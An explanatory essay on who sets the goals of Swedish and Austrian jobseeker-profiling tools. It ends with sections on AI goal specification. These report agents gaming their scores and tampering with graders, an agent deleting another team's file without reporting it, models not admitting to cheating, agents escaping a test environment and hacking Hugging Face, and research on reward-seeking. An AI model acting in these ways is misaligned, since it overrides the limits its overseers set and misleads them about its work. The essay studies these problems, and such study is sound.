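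An inquiry of this kind can lead an agency to stop using a system. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a model that flagged people for benefit fraud checks, after a media investigation in November 2024 and an IMY inquiry that began in June 2025. If the employment service also dropped its tool, caseworkers would presumably choose the participants again, and the large differences the auditors found in 2020 could return.

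### Four answers to who comes first

The government's standing instruction gives the employment service three main tasks: match jobseekers with employers efficiently, give priority to people further from the labour market, and help raise employment permanently. The first and third mainly serve economic growth, and the second mainly serves the welfare of individuals. These aims can conflict, as they did in the choice between Otto and Karl.

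Official documents and the tool itself resolve the conflict differently.

| Source | Who should come first |
|---|---|
| Government instruction | People further from the labour market |
| Riksrevisionen, February 2020 | People who benefit more from costly help |
| Riksrevisionen, March 2021 | People further from the labour market, judged by several factors including age |
| Assessment tool | People in the middle, for Rusta och matcha |

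The agency could reconcile some of these goals by reserving Rusta och matcha for jobseekers with middling prospects and still giving priority to those with the worst prospects by spending more on them through other programmes. To check whether it does, an auditor would have to add up what each group receives from all programmes, because even perfect compliance with the tool's recommendations would not show who gets priority overall.

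Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish employment service, also uses more than one definition of success. It publishes ratings of the private providers based on a model similar to the tool's. The model estimates each participant's chance of getting a job or starting a course of study, so that providers with harder cases are not at a disadvantage. The tool, as researchers described it, counts only jobs. A participant who enrols in a nursing course would therefore count as a success for the provider, but not in the forecast that decided whether they got a place.

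None of the reviews set out to test the goal. The standard in both audits was parliament's aim that labour market policy should contribute to a well-functioning labour market. Nearly any choice of outcome and limits is compatible with that aim. The 2021 audit examined whether the government's instructions conflicted. It criticised the annual letters in which ministers tell the agency which groups to favour, for leaving the agency less room to judge who was furthest from work. But it did not define "further from the labour market" or address how much benefit the agency should give up to put those people first.

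Of IMY's five questions, the one about necessity comes closest to addressing the goal of profiling, because IMY cannot judge which data the agency needs without knowing their purpose. But if the purpose is only to assess jobseekers' need for support, most facts that improve the forecast will seem relevant, whatever outcome is being forecast. IMY has objected to vague purposes before. In *Yttrande över Ny reglering för den arbetsmarknadspolitiska verksamheten (SOU 2025:74)*, its comments on a proposed new law, IMY complained that the law would permit the use of data for "labour market policy activities" without explaining what these were.

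### Who should decide?

Parliament has the best claim to decide who comes first, because the choice divides public money between groups of citizens. It could pass a rule such as "when places are short, exclude those with the best prospects first". That rule would settle the choice between the last two columns of the invented example. The usual objection is that parliament cannot supervise a neural network or revise its limits whenever the budget changes, but the rule would require neither, and members could debate it without knowing how the network works.

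Political direction can also be too detailed. The auditors found that three in four registered jobseekers belonged to a group that the agency considered disadvantaged. Giving these groups priority therefore means prioritising most jobseekers, and each group includes people who will easily find work. Riksrevisionen would prefer ministers to name fewer groups and let the agency analyse who is furthest from work. This would probably direct help more accurately, but it would also make the choice less visible, since voters can object to a minister's list more easily than to the formula for $u(d)$.

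*The agency* knows its data, capacity and programmes better than anyone else. But it also has to meet its volume goals, which gives it a reason to define need to fit the number of places it can afford. If it both chooses the goal and reports on its own success, it could choose a goal that is easy to meet. The findings about managers' limited understanding make it even less suitable as the only judge.

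Caseworkers would each set a different goal, depending on their attitudes. What they learn about people in interviews is more useful for deciding on exceptions. The agency could make it easier to overrule a refusal, require a written reason, and track the outcomes of people who got a place this way. If these people gained more than others, the limits would need changing.

Jobseekers have the most at stake, and de Fine Licht and colleagues recommend involving them in decision-making. Individuals can decide whether to take up a place, as long as refusing carries no penalty, but their wishes cannot settle who gets the last place, since Karl and Otto would each have good reason to want it. Jobseekers as a group could still help choose the rule, provided that both those below the lower limit and those who got places are represented. People who have been out of work for years may be the least likely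 to attend a consultation, so the agency would have to seek them out and pay them for their time.

Another approach is to agree on a fair procedure when people cannot agree on the goal. In a well-known version from health care, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed four conditions for decisions about scarce treatment. The decision and its reasons must be public. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, even if they lose out. People must be able to challenge the decision and have it revised in light of new evidence. Finally, someone must enforce the first three conditions.

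Going by researchers' descriptions, the Swedish tool falls short on the first and third conditions. The agency does not tell jobseekers about the limits, and its letters give them little basis for a challenge. On the second condition, "We have 1,500 fewer places this year" is a relevant reason for refusing somebody, and most people would accept it as honest. But it does not explain why the agency refused *this* person instead of one at the other end of the range, so the agency would need a further reason for moving one limit and not the other.

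A fair procedure can still produce a bad goal, which is its main weakness. Well-organised groups may dominate it, and officials may hold a consultation after they have decided. It also takes time, while an agency may have to change its limits within weeks of a budget cut. For these reasons, it works better for making and reviewing the main rule than for approving each adjustment.

The most workable arrangement is probably to divide the task. Parliament would decide what counts as a good outcome and which end of the range to cut when places are short, after hearing from jobseekers and caseworkers. The agency would set the limits under that rule and publish every change, with the number of people it adds or excludes and their estimated chances of finding work. Riksrevisionen could then check the changes against parliament's decision. If an evaluation found that the programme did not help people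 near the lower limit, the agency would have to take that evidence to parliament and ask for a different rule and money for something that might.

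## What does this teach about specifying goals for higher-stakes AI?

Developers of more powerful AI systems also have to turn an aim into something a computer can score. This task, *goal specification*, is part of the *alignment problem* of getting AI systems to do what people want. Training pushes a system towards whatever raises its score, even when that differs from what the designers intended.

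Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives an example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Developers trained an agent, a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, to get the highest possible score. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

The score in that game was a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what people care about. Profiling targets, such as the 90 days of work that stood for good prospects in AMAS, are also proxies. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is more general: a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Suppose a minister judges an employment service by how many people go twelve months without work, and any job resets the count. Managers could bring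 the figure close to zero, without improving anyone's prospects, by putting everyone who reaches the eleventh month in a four-week subsidised job.

### What an incomplete goal can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out mathematically when an incomplete goal does harm. In their model, a person cares about $L$ features of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the machine raises the proxy as far as it can. If the process settles down, then

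$$s_k^{*} = b_k \quad \text{for every feature } k \text{ that the proxy omits}$$

Here $s_k^{*}$ is the final level of the omitted feature and $b_k$ is the lowest level it can reach. The machine reduces the feature to $b_k$ because, at any higher level, the machine can give up some of that feature to get more of one included in its objective.

In an invented example, an agency has 100 hours of counselling a week. It spends $x$ hours getting people into any job quickly and the rest finding jobs that suit them. The value of its work is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{100-x}$, so the first hours spent on either do the most good. Only quick placements count in its performance figures.

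| Hours on quick placements | Hours on suitable jobs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The agency starts at 30 hours, and at first it changes for the better in response to the performance figures. An evaluator who looked early would conclude that the measure worked.

The damage stops at 10.0 because hours cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases with no such floor. By that theorem, a machine pursuing any incomplete proxy will eventually push the total value below any given level, provided that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, and that the omitted features can get bad enough.

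The theorem also assumes that the machine never stops optimising and that nobody changes its goal. Employment services are far from meeting these assumptions, because they have fixed budgets and labour law sets minimum standards for the jobs they can offer. A system that could act in many areas of life with few such limits would come closer to meeting them, though the theorem does not show that any existing system does.

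Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The machine could leave every omitted feature as it is, but that requires someone to know what has been omitted. People could instead keep revising the proxy so that it always covers what matters most at the time. In the example, the agency would have to change its performance figures when it reached 50 hours. Revision is guaranteed to help only if the machine wastes no resources, changes things slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with the revisions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises, which in the example would mean stopping at 50 hours.

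### A health-care algorithm with a different target

The clearest measurement of how the choice of target variable affects a model's results comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that helps decide which patients join a programme that gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, US health systems apply such models to about 200 million people a year.

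The model predicted the cost of a patient's care in the coming year equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This was because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Leaving race out of the model did not help, because the bias was in the outcome it predicted.

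Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, with the same predictors and method, and changed only the target.

| Target variable | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
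| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A hospital could have defended any of these targets, yet the share of Black patients among those selected nearly doubled between the first and the last. (A more dramatic figure from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until the gap in health disappeared.)

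The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

These results show who would be selected, not whether anyone's health would improve. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the sickest patients gain most from the programme. Employment services made the same assumption about high-risk jobseekers, and it was wrong for counselling in Flanders. The number of recorded conditions is also a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

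Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the original mistake. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test, because it reliably measures how much care people *use*. Someone would have had to ask whether use was the right thing to measure.

### Where the comparison holds

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists algorithms in health care and welfare among real examples of AI that is out of line with human values. Higher-stakes AI most closely resembles profiling in the first step, where a convenient measure replaces an aim that people dispute or cannot easily measure. The convenient data were cost records for hospitals and registers for employment services. Developers who train a coding agent can easily count how many automated tests its code passes, but they will find it harder to score whether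 the next programmer will understand the code.

The comparison is looser for the effects of an action. A profiling target leaves out what the help achieves, whereas an agent's score usually depends on what its actions achieve, but only on the effects that somebody thought to include. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several software teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This would have counted as a success if the agent had been scored only on free space.

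Past decisions also shape later data in both jobseeker profiling and agent training, but this happens much faster in agent training. An agent in training learns directly from the results of its own attempts, so a shortcut that scores well once becomes more likely on the next attempt.

Human review has a similar weakness in both cases. In the American hospital, doctors made most of the decisions about who joined the programme. The patients who joined were 19.2% Black, barely more than the 18.3% expected from a random draw among patients with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors saw one patient at a time, and they could not tell from any single file that the scores ranked Black patients too low. The Austrian court relied on advisers' freedom to depart from a score, but that freedom gave advisers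 no say over the 90 days. A person who approves an AI agent's actions one by one is in much the same position.

### What agents can do that profiling models cannot

A profiling model only produces a score, so Goodhart's law affects profiling through people. Caseworkers and managers can notice that a jobseeker would count as a success if someone found him a four-week job. An AI agent can itself plan several steps ahead and try one route after another, and some of those routes may exploit a flaw in how it is scored.

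The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should have respected. The test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

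Some developers have nearly eliminated cheating in these tests, so it is not a fixed property of powerful agents. But an agent that cheated in only 0.8% of cases would still do so 48,000 times if it handled the files of the six million people on the French register. The real number could be much higher or lower, because the test scenarios are not a sample of an employment service's work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, since AISI reports that they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood what the rules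 allowed.

Cheating on a test can also affect systems outside it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA describes the incident in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors").

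### A second gap, between the goal and what the system learns

An agent may also learn to pursue something other than its written objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies *reward-seeking*, in which a model acts on what it believes its *grader* (whatever scores its answers) rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flaw in the scoring out of habit, without any idea of a grader, and a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as it believes good behaviour scores well.

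This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, so the researchers changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. According to one set, the grader rewards a certain style of computer code, $f$, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. The other set reverses the two. The measure is

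$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points. The gap would be 0 for a model unaffected by either side and −100 for one that always followed the other authority.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow over training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gaps stayed small. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

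To check the method, the researchers also tested a model that others had deliberately trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, which suggests that the method measures something real. But the o3 results come from unfinished versions of an older model with implanted beliefs, so they do not show how common reward-seeking is in the products people use.

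Profiling has only the first gap, between the aim and the written target. When the health-care manufacturer changed its target, the new model predicted that target, and most of the measured bias disappeared. A developer who corrects an agent's objective still has to find out whether the agent has learned to pursue the corrected objective or only to satisfy whoever is checking.

### Is there one intention to recover?

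Many researchers treat a badly specified goal as a technical gap between what somebody wants and what they wrote down. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for example, a person has complete preferences but cannot list them all. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. On this view, better methods of learning what people want would solve most of the problem.

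Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, object that there is often no complete standard for a system to learn. They distinguish *normative uncertainty*, where the system has yet to learn facts it needs to act well, from *normative indeterminacy*, where people have not agreed on a standard. The choice between Karl, who would gain more from counselling, and Otto, who is in the worse position, is a case of indeterminacy. A survey could show how many voters favour each man, but the agency would still have to decide whether a majority is enough to settle the choice.

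Gabriel takes a position between the two. He accepts that getting a system to follow given values is a technical problem, but adds that choosing those values is a *normative* one. Learning from people's behaviour cannot settle which values to choose, because people can want things that harm themselves or others, and they adjust what they want when they have few opportunities. If a trained bookkeeper has been rejected so often that she now applies only for cleaning jobs, a system that learns from her applications will infer that she prefers cleaning work.

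The health-care case fits the technical view fairly well, because almost everyone would agree that a sicker patient should not rank below a healthier one merely because their care costs less. But the programme was partly meant to save money, and the manufacturer's new target combined health and cost, so somebody had to decide how much weight to give each.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that most technical work imagines one person instructing one agent, whereas an employment service has to weigh the claims of many people against each other. One way to tell a poorly specified goal from a disagreement about values is to give everyone concerned the same facts. If they then agree, the designers need a better target. If they still disagree, no target will be correct for all of them, and the designers need a fair way to choose one.

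Gabriel discusses several such ways. People might build on principles that most societies already accept, such as human rights, but these do not settle who gets the last counselling place. Or they might ask what rule they would choose if they did not know who they were, a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone with an equal chance of being Karl or Otto would lower their expected risk by 10 points if the place went to Karl and by 1.5 if it went to Otto. Someone who mainly feared ending up in the worst position might still choose Otto. Gabriel thinks that people in this situation would lean towards the worst-off, though they would not have to.

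That leaves voting and discussion. Dobbe and colleagues want people affected by a system to be able to challenge its design at every stage, and to leave it if they are dissatisfied. If serious dissent persists, they argue, developers should keep open the option of not building the system. This is good advice for a product that nobody needs, but if an employment service abandons its model, a caseworker still has to choose which of two jobseekers gets the one available place.

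### Published rules for AI models

Some AI companies now publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Such a document can include several aims and guidance for when they conflict, which a single target variable cannot. Outsiders can also compare a model's behaviour with the text. In these respects the companies offer more than the Austrian employment service did when it published its 90-day criterion without giving a reason for it.

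But publication does not give the public a say. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented. He also describes a proposal to settle the fundamental goals of AI by voting and discussion and to delegate the detailed rules. A parliament and an employment service divide their work in a similar way, but no parliament represents all the users of a model used in a hundred countries. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have since written about alignment as the fair treatment of competing claims, in a 2025 paper cited in *Positive Alignment* (2026).

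### Which lessons carry over

The most useful lesson for developers is to try several defensible targets before choosing one, and to compare who gains and who loses under each. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with existing records, before the new models affected any patient. Developers of agents can do something similar by training copies of an agent with different scoring rules and comparing their behavior, including behavior the rules don't score.

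Someone with the power to change the objective also has to review it, separately from individual decisions. Profiling systems can run for years on a target that nobody has defended. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests that the danger grows as a system gets better at its task, because early gains can turn into losses while the score keeps rising.

Other lessons do not carry over. An agency can test a profiling model on old records and expect it to treat new jobseekers the same way. But a reward-seeking agent may behave well in a test because it believes it is being graded, so developers also have to vary what it believes about grading, as Højmark and colleagues did.

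Fixed rules are also less dependable when they are given to an AI model as instructions. When the AMS decided that no one under 25 should be in the low group, the software applied the rule every time. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 AI models cybersecurity tasks with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. If an action must never happen, developers therefore need to withhold the access that makes it possible.

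Goals may be easier to specify for advanced AI in one respect. A profiling model learns from recorded outcomes, so it cannot be trained to predict "a job that suits this person" unless someone has recorded which past jobs were suitable. A language model can be given that goal in words, ask the jobseeker what she wants and take her answer into account. But its developers still have to decide which responses to reward in training, and if they reward those that jobseekers rate highly within the first five minutes, they will again have chosen a measure for its convenience.
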